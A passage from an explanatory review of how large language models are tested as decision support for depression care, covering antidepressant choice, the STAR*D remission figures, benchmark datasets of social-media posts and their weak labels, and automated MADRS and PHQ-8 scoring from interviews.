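# Large language models as clinical decision support for depression

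## Treating depression, and what a language model is asked to do

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for example by warning that two drugs interact harmfully or suggesting a next treatment. Researchers have recently tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for most of the decisions in depression care, from recognising depression in a person's writing to choosing a new drug when the last one did not help. Psychiatry is a natural place to try them because people describe mental illness in words and clinicians treat much of it in words too, as Obradovich, Khalsa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry*.

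### Diagnosis and first treatment

Major depressive disorder affects about one adult in six at some point in life, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A diagnosis under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The other symptoms include poor sleep, changed appetite, tiredness, trouble concentrating, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. No laboratory test or brain scan can diagnose the disorder. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (Lam, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), a national treatment guideline, suggests a blood count and a thyroid test to rule out anaemia and thyroid disease, which can look like depression.

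The criteria also exclude anyone who has ever had mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, or its milder form, hypomania. Such a person has bipolar depression, and an antidepressant may be the wrong drug because it can set off a manic episode. The two kinds of depression can look the same at an appointment, and only the patient's history separates them, so a case description that leaves it out can mislead a doctor or a language model.

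Studies often measure depression with two scales, the PHQ-9 and the MADRS. On the PHQ-9, the patient answers nine questions for a total of 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more usually leads to a full assessment. On the MADRS, a clinician rates ten items after an interview for a total of 0 to 60. Higher scores on both scales mean more severe depression. Response usually means that the score has fallen by at least half, and remission means that it is near normal. For example, a patient whose MADRS score falls from 40 to 20 has responded but is still ill.

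Mild depression may not need medication. *Management of Major Depressive Disorder in Adults* (Coles and Wise, 2025), a summary of the Canadian guideline, lists supervised exercise for at least nine weeks as a first-choice treatment on its own. Treatment for more severe depression usually starts with psychotherapy, an antidepressant or both. Lam and colleagues allow roughly 8 to 16 weeks to reach remission, then another 6 to 24 months of treatment to keep the illness from coming back.

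Antidepressants fall into classes, mostly according to the brain chemicals they act on. Each class has its own hazards.

| Class | Example | A typical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) | Sertraline | Stomach or bowel bleeding, especially with painkillers such as ibuprofen |
| Serotonin-norepinephrine reuptake inhibitor (SNRI) | Venlafaxine | Raised blood pressure |
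| Norepinephrine-dopamine reuptake inhibitor | Bupropion | Seizures in people prone to them |
| Noradrenergic and specific serotonergic antidepressant | Mirtazapine | Increased appetite and weight gain |
| Tricyclic | Amitriptyline | Damage to the heart's rhythm in overdose |
| Monoamine oxidase inhibitor (MAOI) | Tranylcypromine | A dangerous surge in blood pressure after foods such as mature cheese |

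Lam and colleagues report that adults under 25 show more suicidal behaviour on antidepressants than on placebo during early treatment, a warning that applies across antidepressant classes. They ask clinicians to watch every patient closely for the first four weeks.

### When the first drug fails

If a patient has not responded after four to six weeks of treatment, NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022), guidance for the health service in England, recommends looking for a reason before changing the treatment. The patient may not be taking the tablets, another illness or trouble at home may be keeping the depression going, or the diagnosis may be wrong.

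The next-step treatment is what the clinician prescribes after an earlier treatment has failed or helped too little. The simplest option is to raise the dose, though NICE warns that a higher dose may work no better. Switching means replacing the drug with another, from the same class or a different one. Augmentation means adding a second drug, such as lithium, an antipsychotic or an antidepressant from another class. The clinician can also add psychotherapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change habits of thought and action.

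Brain stimulation usually comes later. Electroconvulsive therapy uses a current to cause a brief seizure under anaesthetic, and transcranial magnetic stimulation sends magnetic pulses through the scalp. NICE also covers an implanted vagus nerve stimulator for treatment-resistant depression, which is depression that has not improved enough after at least two drug trials, each at a sufficient dose for a sufficient time.

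Guidelines list these options without firmly ranking them. The American College of Physicians recommends switching to another drug or to cognitive behavioural therapy, or adding either one to the current drug. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the college rates the evidence for all of these options as low-certainty.

The largest study of how patients fare on this path is the American trial STAR*D, which enrolled 4,041 adults seeking ordinary care at 41 clinics. Everyone began with the SSRI citalopram. Those who did not recover could take up to three further steps, switching or adding treatments each time. The trial's investigators, led by John Rush, summarized the results in *Acute and longer-term outcomes in depressed outpatients* (2006). Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the patient-level data in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates* and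 found much lower remission rates.

| Remission | Original summary (2006) | Reanalysis (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 36.8% | 25.5% |
| Step 2 | 30.6% | 21.3% |
| Step 3 | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Step 4 | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| All steps together | 67% | 35.0% |

Part of the difference comes from the scale each analysis used. The 2006 summary used a questionnaire that patients completed at clinic visits. Pigott and colleagues used the Hamilton scale, which the protocol had named as the main measure. Interviewers administered it by telephone without knowing the patient's stage of treatment. Patients with no final Hamilton score counted as not remitted. The reanalysis also left out 931 people who had no qualifying Hamilton score at the start, 99 of whom already had scores in the healthy range.

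More than half of the gap between 67% and 35% comes from how the two analyses count patients who dropped out. The 67% is a projection of what would have happened if nobody had left the trial, and it assumes that those who left would have recovered as often as those who stayed. About a third of patients left after each of the first two steps, and almost half left after the third. Applying the same calculation to the reanalysis's recovery rates for each step gives about 54%, so dropout accounts for about 19 of the 32 percentage points.

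The original investigators reject the lower figure. They argue that the questionnaire caught patients who improved and then left without a Hamilton interview, and that excluding more than 900 people defeats the purpose of an inclusive trial. These arguments have some merit, but when Pigott and colleagues used the questionnaire to fill in missing Hamilton scores, the total rose only to 41.3%. For a patient asking about the odds of remission at the outset, 35 to 41% is a more accurate estimate than 67%. None of these figures isolates the effect of the drugs, because the trial had no placebo group. In both analyses, the chance of remission drops sharply after the second step.

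### Why the choice is hard

Trials do not clearly show which drug is best. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) pooled 522 trials with 116,477 participants and found that every drug beat placebo. The odds of response ranged from 1.37 times the placebo odds for reboxetine to 2.13 times for amitriptyline. If 35 of every 100 patients responded on placebo (an assumed figure, for illustration), about 42 would respond on reboxetine and 53 on amitriptyline. The uncertainty around most comparisons is wide. The Canadian guideline names six drugs as the most effective, but they span four classes in Coles and Wise's list, so this narrows the choice less than it seems to.

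These trials also provide little evidence about what to do when a first treatment fails. Cipriani and colleagues excluded trials in which a fifth or more of the participants had treatment-resistant depression, and trials in patients with serious physical illness. STAR*D cannot supply the missing evidence, because patients could refuse options they disliked and almost all did. Those who switched treatment were sicker than those who added a drug, so the two strategies cannot be compared fairly.

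The choice therefore depends on other things, such as side effects, which differ a good deal between drugs. King's College London's *Research establishes wide variation in physical side-effects of antidepressants* (2025) reports an average weight loss of about 2.5 kg on agomelatine and a gain of about 2 kg on maprotiline, mostly over about eight weeks. Even drugs with similar remission rates can differ in harm. In _Restoring STAR*D_, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two drugs that the trial's doctors added to citalopram. Remission was 25.0% with bupropion and 25.8% with buspirone, but new suicidal thoughts appeared in 3.6% of patients on bupropion and 13.9% of those on buspirone. This is a single unreplicated finding from a preprint, and the researchers did not expect it.

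An invented patient, aged 58, has taken sertraline at a full dose for eight weeks without benefit. She has high blood pressure and once had a seizure. She stopped mirtazapine years ago because she gained weight, and she does not want to take it or gain weight again. Venlafaxine could raise her blood pressure, and bupropion could provoke another seizure. Choosing her next treatment well means weighing her illnesses, past drugs and wishes together. He et al. fairly describe the usual way of doing this as trial and error.

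### What a language model does with a case description

Suppose a doctor types that description into a chatbot and asks for the next treatment. The prompt is this text plus any standing instructions the software adds. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network, which is a large set of weighted mathematical functions, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training on vast amounts of text sets the weights, and further training adjusts them towards answers that people find useful. Many current models also use the same process to generate lengthy working before the answer.

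Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If the network gives token *i* a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, the token's probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word is "venlafaxine" with probability 60%, "bupropion" with 30% and "mirtazapine" with 10%. At 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%; at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to zero, the software picks "venlafaxine" virtually every time, but at higher temperatures the same patient can get different advice on different tries. Some products give the user no control over the setting. The percentages measure how well each word fits the text, not how likely the drug is to work.

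Obradovich and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can also change the output. Retrieval is one way to steer the output. Before the model answers, a search program looks through a chosen collection, such as guidelines or drug labels, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A guideline-prompted model is a simpler version, in which someone has put treatment-guideline text in the prompt beforehand. Both methods leave the network's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters them by training the model further on selected examples.

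Older kinds of decision support include rule-based and statistically trained systems. A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote, such as "if the patient has had seizures, exclude bupropion". It gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can inspect its rules, but it needs the facts entered in a fixed format and cannot handle situations nobody foresaw. A statistically trained system learns from past patients' records to estimate how likely a patient is to respond to each drug, and researchers can check those estimates against what happens. A general language model can handle ordinary prose and unforeseen combinations of facts, but its training does not normally link case descriptions to the outcomes of the treatments it suggests.

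Designers can combine the approaches. Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, 2025) are building a system in which a language model takes the patient's history in conversation. The drug advice comes from statistical models, and the patient receives it as pre-written text.

Which language model a study used matters a great deal. An early test on choosing the next antidepressant used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since superseded several times. As of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most published clinical tests used older models, partly because publication is slow. For example, He and colleagues submitted their review in December 2025, and it came out the following May. A newer model can answer the same case differently, so it may not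 repeat GPT-4's mistakes, and it won't necessarily match GPT-4's good scores.

### How researchers score the answers

Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of real or invented patients. A run is one presentation of a vignette to a model. Because a model's answers vary between runs, researchers often run each vignette many times, but this doesn't increase the number of patients covered.

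No trial can show which drug is best for the 58-year-old above, so researchers usually compare the model's answer with an expert reference, which is the set of answers given by a panel of specialists. A poor choice is a drug that the panel marks as unsuitable or contraindicated for that patient, as it might mark bupropion for her. Matching the panel shows that a model chooses as specialists would, but not whether patients get better.

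Raw agreement can make a model look better than it is because some agreement happens by chance, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. If a model and a psychiatrist each label half of the same 100 cases urgent, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which is 30/50, or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

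The usual measures for yes-or-no questions are sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. If 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity detects 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also flags 90 of the 900 who are not depressed, so more than half of the 170 people it flags are not depressed.

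Under-triage is the error of advising less urgent care than the situation requires, such as a routine appointment for someone who plans to die that night. Over-reliance is an error by the person using the system, as when a doctor who would have avoided bupropion for the woman with the seizure prescribes it because the software suggested it.

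## Recognising depression in written posts

Many early tests of language models in mental health used social media posts, because people write openly about their moods there and researchers can collect the text in bulk. In this task, called mental-health analysis, a program decides whether a single post shows depression, stress or suicidal thoughts. It may also have to name a likely cause, such as losing a job, and explain its decision. At most, its answers identify people who may need an assessment and haven't asked for one; they don't determine anyone's treatment.

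### One post, worked through

An invented post reads: "Lost the warehouse job in March. Since then I sleep till two and I'm still tired. I've stopped going to band practice and I don't even miss it. Mum rings and I let it ring. I'm dead weight." A good answer might look like this:

| Part of the answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Depression: yes |
| Evidence | Sleeping late; tiredness; no interest in the band; "dead weight", which suggests a feeling of worthlessness |
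| Cause | Jobs and career |
| Explanation | Since losing a job, the writer has had four symptoms of depression and has stopped answering family |

The post describes four symptoms, one fewer than DSM-5 requires for a major depressive episode. But nobody asked the writer about appetite or concentration, so the writer may have symptoms that the post doesn't mention. The post also doesn't mention whether the writer has ever had mania, so bipolar depression remains possible.

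### ChatGPT in 2023

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested four models on 11 datasets and five tasks. Six of the datasets concern mental health, and for these the models had to make a yes-or-no decision, choose among several conditions or choose among several causes. The other five contain conversations, in which the models had to name the emotion in each line or find the earlier line that provoked it.

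ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, was the strongest of the four. The researchers tried several prompts with it, the simplest of which asked whether the writer was likely to have the condition. Asking it only to reason step by step generally made little difference, and adding a sentiment label based on a word list lowered most scores. Asking ChatGPT to consider the emotions in the post and then explain its answer helped on most datasets. The best results came from adding example answers written by doctoral students in quantitative psychology.

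The usual score for this task is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. It equals 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). For the screening test described earlier, precision is 80/170, or 47%, and F1 is 59 out of 100. Each score below is an average of the F1 scores for the possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. MentalRoBERTa is a much smaller network its developers trained on mental-health text and then on each dataset separately.

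| Dataset | Decision | ChatGPT, plain prompt | ChatGPT, with examples | MentalRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression_Reddit | Depression or not | 82.4 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| CLPsych15 | Depression or not | 56.3 | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Dreaddit | Stress or not | 71.8 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| T-SID | Depression, suicide, PTSD or none | 33.3 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| SAD | Cause of stress | 54.1 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| CAMS | Cause of depression or suicidal thoughts | 33.9 | 46.0 | 47.6 |

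Changing a single adjective in the prompt could change ChatGPT's score considerably. On Dreaddit it scored 53.1 when the prompt asked about "any" stress and 71.8 when it asked about "very severe" stress, but on Depression_Reddit "any" worked better. For the three yes-or-no datasets, the plain-prompt scores in the table come from the best wording or one within 0.3 points of it, so someone who had to choose one wording in advance should expect lower scores.

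Yang and colleagues also had three doctoral students rate 163 of ChatGPT's explanations from 0 to 3, where 3 meant close to human quality. When ChatGPT had classified the post correctly, its explanations averaged almost 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability and over 2.5 for completeness. When it had classified the post wrongly, its explanations were about as fluent, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability. In one misclassified post, the writer was quoting a friend's account of a woman attached to an unfaithful boyfriend, and ChatGPT treated the attachment as the writer's own. The paper's description of the explanations as "human-level" is generous, because the raters' agreement on overall quality was only fair (a kappa of 0.36) and they did not score human explanations for comparison.

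### MentaLLaMA

The small specialised networks outperformed ChatGPT but gave no explanations. In *MentalLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to build one open model that both performed well and explained its answers. They gathered ten existing datasets covering eight tasks, and experts wrote 35 sample explanations for each dataset. ChatGPT then generated about 105,000 more. Each prompt contained the post, a few of the expert samples and the dataset's own label, so ChatGPT was explaining an answer it had been given. Its responses still contradicted some of the labels, including more than 30% of those in T-SID, and experts reviewed these cases.

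The team called the dataset IMHI, for Interpretable Mental Health Instruction. They used about 72,000 examples for training, 19,000 for the benchmark, and the rest to choose between versions of the model. The benchmark scores both the label and the explanation. A program scores the explanation by comparing it with a reference text, but its scores correlate only moderately with human ratings.

Fine-tuning Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on these examples produced MentaLLaMA. On Depression_Reddit, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.1 without fine-tuning, while the largest MentaLLaMA scored 85.7. On T-SID, the scores were 25.3 and 75.3. GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, scored 82.0 on Depression_Reddit and 40.5 on T-SID. MentalRoBERTa scored higher than all of these models on both datasets. Human raters gave MentaLLaMA's explanations more than 2.2 out of 3 on average, but rated them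 well below ChatGPT's for psychological soundness.

When the team retrained the model without T-SID and three other datasets, it still scored 70.7 on T-SID, so the gain there did not come only from learning that dataset's peculiarities. However, the remaining training data included SWMH, a much larger dataset that also sorts posts by disorder using indirect labels.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer general models have improved little on these datasets. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of model on eight of them in *Mental-R1*. On Dreaddit, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5, GPT-4o 71.4 and GPT-5 72.9, while MentaLLaMA scored 75.3. The team's own model, also called Mental-R1, scored 80.6 after training that rewarded it for matching the datasets' labels. MentalRoBERTa scored about the same in 2023, though the test posts may not be identical. On a harder dataset with three levels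 of depression, GPT-5 scored 36.2 and Mental-R1 57.1.

Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested how well more recent models sort the Reddit posts in SWMH into depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 76.5 across the four categories, weighted equally, without any training on the dataset. BERT-base, an older network small enough to run in-house, averaged 76.3 after training. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 66.7, partly because 15% of its answers matched none of the permitted labels. Neither commercial model is the strongest its maker now offers.

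Fine-tuning doesn't always bring an advantage. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that general models, run locally and given no examples, were competitive with fine-tuned ones on the DepressionEmo dataset. Still, GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5 but scores just four points higher on Dreaddit, which is hard to explain if that dataset measures how well a model understands distress. Training on a dataset's labels raises scores much more. Fine-tuned models may therefore be learning, in part, how the dataset assigns its labels.

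### What the labels record

Most of these labels are not diagnoses. In SWMH, the label comes from the forum where the post appeared. The unemployed musician's post would be labelled "depression" if it appeared in the depression forum, but the same words in a general forum for venting would be labelled "none" in the full dataset. A reader who saw only the text could not get both right. IMHI's creators describe the labels of SWMH, T-SID and Depression_Reddit as weakly supervised, meaning that they come from indirect rules of this kind. These three datasets provide more than half of IMHI's training examples.

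Models can also score well on forum-labelled posts by spotting the name of the condition. Huynh and Pham found that 69% of the anxiety posts in SWMH contain the word "anxiety" or a variant, and 40% of the depression posts name depression. When they deleted the names of all the conditions and repeated the test, GPT-5.6 Luna's F1 for anxiety fell from 80.6 to 72.0, and that of a small language model fine-tuned on the dataset fell from 81.2 to 55.9. They did not repeat the test with Claude Sonnet 5. Relying on these names is a serious weakness in a screening tool, which is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition.

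Human labels also have problems. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) matched the texts and confirmed that DepSeverity, a widely used benchmark of depression severity, consists of Dreaddit's posts with new labels. None of the source forums is about depression. Chen measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises errors more the further they are from the true label. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.30 when asked directly for a severity level. A simple statistical model scored 0.33 without the post's text, using only Dreaddit's other records about the post, such as its source forum. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.46 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the text does carry some information, but a good part of this benchmark is predictable without it.

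A model can achieve a respectable agreement score and still miss cases. When asked directly for a severity rating, Claude Sonnet 5 rated 33 of DepSeverity's 56 severe posts too low. When it only listed the symptoms present and the label was based on their number, agreement rose, but 49 severe posts were rated too low. Counting symptoms suits an interview, where the clinician asks about each one, but a very ill person may mention only two in a post.

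Other datasets have even less reliable labels. In *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 studies. Some took their labels from users' own statements that they were depressed, and others had a language model label the data. A high score on model-generated labels may mean only that two models agree.

GPT-5.6 Luna kept most of its score after the deletions, so it was doing more than spotting a word. People also choose a depression forum for a reason, so the forum is a noisy label that still carries some information. That may be good enough for following trends across thousands of posts, but it is a poor basis for judging one person, especially since models trained on Reddit often do worse on Twitter or clinical text (*AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis*, 2025).

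Better labels are the more convincing reply. For *ReDSM5* (2025), Bao, Pérez and Parapar had a licensed psychologist read 1,484 Reddit posts, mark the sentences that showed or contradicted each DSM-5 symptom, and write a reason for each mark. The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 of the posts, although all 1,484 came from a collection assembled for depression research. The best of the four systems the researchers trained, a small Llama model, scored an F1 of 54 at naming the symptoms. Naming symptoms is harder than making a yes-or-no decision, and there was little training data, so stricter labels explain only part of the drop from scores in the 80s and 90s. Because one psychologist made the final marks, the dataset cannot show how often a second would have agreed. Chen reports that two experts reached a kappa of 0.69 on DepSign, another Reddit dataset.

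An expert's label still describes the post, not the writer. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with the writers' own reports. Eighty adolescents, recruited through depression and suicide-risk screening in primary care, donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten reasoning models predicted their answers from the messages. The models did better on things visible in a conversation, such as hostile treatment by peers, than on whether the adolescents felt supported. They often took a kind message as proof that its recipient felt cared for, when the recipient had reported otherwise. None of the questionnaires measured depression, so the study did not test diagnosis. The results do suggest that more text will not fix the problem, because the messages did not contain the missing information.

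None of these datasets pairs posts with a diagnosis made in an interview, so a score of 80 or 90 is evidence that a model can reproduce a dataset's labels, but only indirect evidence that it can recognise a depressed person.

### Whether an explanation shows the reason

A fluent explanation does not show why a model chose its label. In the 2023 tests, the model had to answer yes or no before giving its reasoning, so the reasoning could not have caused the answer. MentaLLaMA's training examples also put the label before the explanation, and ChatGPT had written those explanations to fit labels it was given.

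Models can also give fluent explanations that are inaccurate. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), GPT-4.1's explanations of 1,017 posts scored 4.93 out of 5 for coherence, but its F1 for identifying the symptoms that experts had marked was only 55. In *MiraMind*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that plausible explanations from 20 models often read too much into weak cues or gave reasons that did not justify the certainty of the conclusion.

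When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can change the answer. Chen found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 exaggerated severity much less often when they reasoned first. But the written steps may not fully describe how a model reached its label. Mental-R1, for example, sets out five stages of psychological appraisal before it answers. Its training rewarded it for including all five in order and for reaching the right label, but neither reward depended on whether it used the stages to choose the label.

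An explanation is still useful as a list of things to check. When Chen required an exact quotation for every symptom, at least 97.7% of the quotations from the two larger models appeared word for word in the post, so a clinician could find and judge them. Testing whether a quotation affected the answer requires deleting it and running the post again. If the model still labels the musician's post "depression" without "I'm dead weight", the answer did not depend on that sentence, however prominent it was in the explanation.

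## Measuring symptoms from interviews and clinical notes

A clinical interview covers symptoms that a social media post may leave out. The language model has to turn this long conversation into a score on a scale such as the MADRS or the PHQ-9. Drug trials depend on these scores, and clinicians use them to judge whether a treatment is working.

### From a transcript to a score

Many systems work like a trained rater. They find the passages relevant to each item of the scale, rate the item against the scale's written descriptions, and add up the ratings. The MADRS item for reported sadness, for example, runs from 0 to 6. A 2 means the patient is low but brightens easily, a 4 means pervasive gloom that events can still lift or deepen, and a 6 means misery that never varies. Suppose a patient says, "It's there from the moment I wake up. It eases a bit when my daughter comes round." That fits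 a 4, and if the other nine items add up to 23, the total is 27 out of 60.

Rating each item separately lets a clinician check the passage supporting each rating. It also helps the model, because language models can overlook details in the middle of a long text. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) splits the Hamilton depression scale among 15 agents, with one symptom each. Each agent searches the whole interview for evidence, since a patient may mention lying awake while answering a question about anxiety. The agent then writes a justification before giving its rating.

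The scale's descriptions leave some cases unclear, such as whether to count insomnia caused by a noisy neighbour. Vail and colleagues added experts' working rules for such cases to the prompts, including one that excludes insomnia with a clear external cause. With these rules, the model's agreement with human raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.877. This measure falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another.

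A senior rater also re-scored the interviews with the largest discrepancies. The system's scores differed from the senior rater's by 22 points in total across these interviews, and the original clinicians' scores differed by 26. This is weak evidence that the system rates better than clinicians, because the difference is small and comes from a few unusual interviews judged by one person.

### A pipeline for clinical trials

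Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, built a system for drug trials at Clario, a company that works on them. They had 1,602 recorded interviews of about 40 minutes each. The interviewers had followed SIGMA, a script of questions for the MADRS. Reviewers had then rescored the interviews from the recordings, and their scores served as the reference.

The pipeline first transcribes the audio and works out who is speaking. The team checked this step against eight interviews they had transcribed by hand. Matched utterances shared about three-quarters of their words, so some errors reach the later steps.

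For each of the ten MADRS items, GPT-4.1 then receives the full transcript and the item's script, and returns the numbers of the first and last utterances in each relevant passage. On 14 interviews the team had labelled, GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 98 out of 100, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 62. The scripted questions make the passages easy to find, so GPT-4.1 may do worse on an ordinary consultation.

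The ratings come from RoBERTa, a much smaller network that the team fine-tuned on 1,100 of the interviews. For each item, it estimates six probabilities: that the rating is above 0, above 1, and so on up to above 5. Its rating is the number of these probabilities that are at least one half. A sadness rating of 4 therefore means that the first four probabilities reached one half and the last two did not. On 251 test interviews, the model's totals had a correlation of 0.867 with the reviewers' totals. The interviewing clinicians' totals had a correlation of 0.963 with the reviewers', but both groups were scoring the same conversation, and two clinicians who each conducted their own interview might agree less.

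The last step flags clinicians' ratings that may break the scoring rules. A classifier compares the clinician's ten ratings with a reference set to find patterns of disagreement. Each test used 305 interviews, 30 of which reviewers had marked as problematic.

| Reference ratings | Problem interviews caught (of 30) | Sound interviews wrongly flagged (of 275) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' | 24 | 12 |
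| Pipeline's own | 8 | 36 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers had marked interviews as problematic based on these same disagreements, and a person must re-score every interview before the classifier can run. Without that re-scoring, as the second row shows, the pipeline misses most of the problems, and about four in five of its flags are false alarms.

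### What a correlation hides

The figure of 0.867 is a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank patients. Suppose an expert gives five patients MADRS totals of 8, 14, 22, 30 and 37, and a model gives them 14, 20, 28, 36 and 43. The correlation is 1, but each of the model's scores is six points too high. Many trials count a total of 10 or less as remission, so the first patient is in remission by the expert's score but not by the model's.

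Mean absolute error is the average distance in points between predicted and reference scores, ignoring direction. Fodor and colleagues report both measures for RoBERTa and for GPT-4.1, which rated the same interviews from a prompt without fine-tuning.

| | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, GPT-4.1 | Mean error, RoBERTa | Mean error, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner tension (0–6) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
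| Reduced sleep (0–6) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Suicidal thoughts (0–6) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Total (0–60) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.96 | 4.04 |

GPT-4.1 ranked patients more accurately than RoBERTa on inner tension and sleep, but its scores were further from the reviewers' scores. RoBERTa had probably learned from its training examples where these reviewers draw the line between, say, a 3 and a 4. GPT-4.1 did worse on both ranking and point error for suicidal thoughts, and the researchers suggest that its safety training may interfere. An average error of three points is modest on a 60-point scale, but the average doesn't show how often the error reaches ten points.

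Depression scores that are consistently too high or too low can change who gets help. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested this on 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a research collection in which people talk to an on-screen interviewer operated by a human. The participants had also completed the PHQ-8, which is scored from 0 to 24 and omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters.

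Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC in their typical set-ups, 0.81 and 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random depressed person above a random person who is not depressed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among 100 people like these, 30 of whom would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. AUC does not measure this difference because it depends only on how a model ranks people.

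Across the raters, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points. Lin's models were fairly small. Larger models ranked people better, but their scores were no closer to the right level.

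A clinic can correct much of this by comparing the model's scores with questionnaires from its own patients. When Lin used 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and pairs of raters reached different decisions for 20% of participants, down from 40%.

### Severity is harder than detection

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (Xian, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on English and Chinese interviews. On the English interviews, all four models had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, but sensitivity ranged from 34% for GPT-4o-mini to 66% for DeepSeek-R1.

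The researchers then asked DeepSeek-V3 alone to sort the English interviews by severity. It identified 1% of the mild cases and none of the moderate or severe ones. Its accuracy for severe depression was still 92%, because few participants were severely depressed and it was right about everyone else. The AUC was 0.61 for mild depression, 0.69 for moderate and 0.77 for severe, so the model's probabilities contained some information about severity, though least for mild cases. The prompt required the probabilities to add up to 1 across the labels. Dividing them among several grades of depression may have left each grade's probability too low for it to be chosen. If so, a different scoring rule would recover some cases.

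Newer models still make many errors when simply detecting depression. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, gave DAIC-WOZ interviews to five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 79% of participants correctly, Grok 4.3 about 72%, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 about 70%. Since roughly 30% of people in this collection score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a program that called nobody depressed would also be right about 70% of the time. Unlike that program, the models identified depressed people, but they also wrongly flagged others. The team's own method, which has a small open model analyse family, work and other themes separately, reached 85%. On the usual test set of 47 people, its lead over Claude amounts to three more correct classifications.

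*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) has the lowest mean error in points on these interviews, at 2.47, compared with 2.82 to 4.83 for the other methods tested in the paper. Its system gathers evidence for each PHQ-8 item and adds up the item scores. It uses only the participants' words because earlier research found that many systems trained on DAIC-WOZ had learned from the interviewer's questions, which partly reveal the answers. That shortcut would fail in a clinic where the interviewer asks different questions.

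### Everyday conversations and clinical notes

An automated estimate of depression severity is more useful when nobody has measured a patient's symptoms than after a structured interview, which already provides a score. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate severity from ordinary conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, which funded the study and has a commercial interest in the result.

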